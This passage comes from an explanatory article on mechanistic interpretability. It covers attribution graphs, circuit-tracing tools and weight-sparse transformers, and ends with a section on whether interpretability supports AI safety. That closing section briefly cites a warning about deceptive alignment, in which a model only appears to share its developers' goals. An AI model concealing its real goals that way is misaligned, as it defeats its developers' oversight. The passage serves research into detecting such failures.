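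Replacing all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with these features preserved its most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The original model had completed all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To explain a single prediction, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms that make up for whatever the features miss. They also keep the attention weights and the normalisation at their original values. The resulting model gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum. The contribution of one feature to another is

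activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. Pruning the graph usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Although the outputs match exactly, the graph does not explain the error terms. In one example, about 61% of the influence on the output came from the input through features, and the rest involved error terms. The graph may also describe a different mechanism from the one in the model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model and measured the effects on other features. The graph's estimates of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measurements. A separate test compared how changes affected the original model and its replacement. The effects agreed reasonably well one layer later but diverged over further layers.

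Because the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't show how the model determines where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Predicting "Sally" here is a typical task for an induction head. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why the model attended to it.

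This gap would be serious in the Markov networks. A graph for 2-Gen could show which earlier states contributed to a prediction, but not that Att2 selected them by matching the state before each one. Gibson and colleagues could trace that step because they treated queries and keys as separate operations. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model's answer may depend on a feature having been suppressed.

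Attribution graphs are more informative when the main steps happen in the features. *ADAG* (2026) discusses the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Manual analyses of Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B found very similar circuits, which first recall the state and then its capital. This is some evidence that different models can share a mechanism, at least for a simple two-step question.

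Anthropic released software for making such graphs in May 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Interpreting them also takes considerable work. ADAG automates part of this work by grouping components by what influences them and what they influence, then having a language model describe each group.

### Training networks that are easier to trace

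Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, took the opposite approach and trained models to have simple circuits from the start. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

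They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct choice. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact model severely harmed the model's performance, which is evidence that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

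The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP produces one signal that detects any opening quotation mark and another that gives its type, single or double. An attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the mark and the second as a value to copy its type. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit shows why the head attends to the opening mark.

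These results cover 20 hand-picked choices, so they do not show what share of a model's behaviour small circuits could explain. Gao and colleagues worked out three of the circuits by hand, which took about a day each. On more complex tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing activity with its average is an imperfect test of a circuit.

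The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so they also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned connections that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

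The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. But one weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so an explanation of its role in one task may not hold in another.

### Evidence from circuits and AI safety

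Incomplete explanations matter most when people rely on them to judge whether a model is safe. In their survey, Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. But they also consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods miss.

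Barez and colleagues therefore discuss how researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence, and present mechanistic interpretability as one approach among many. One risk they discuss is false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding of a model. They also cite recent calls for claims about mechanisms to be reproducible and falsifiable. Gao and colleagues' account of bracket counting was falsifiable because it predicted errors on long lists that the model might not have made.
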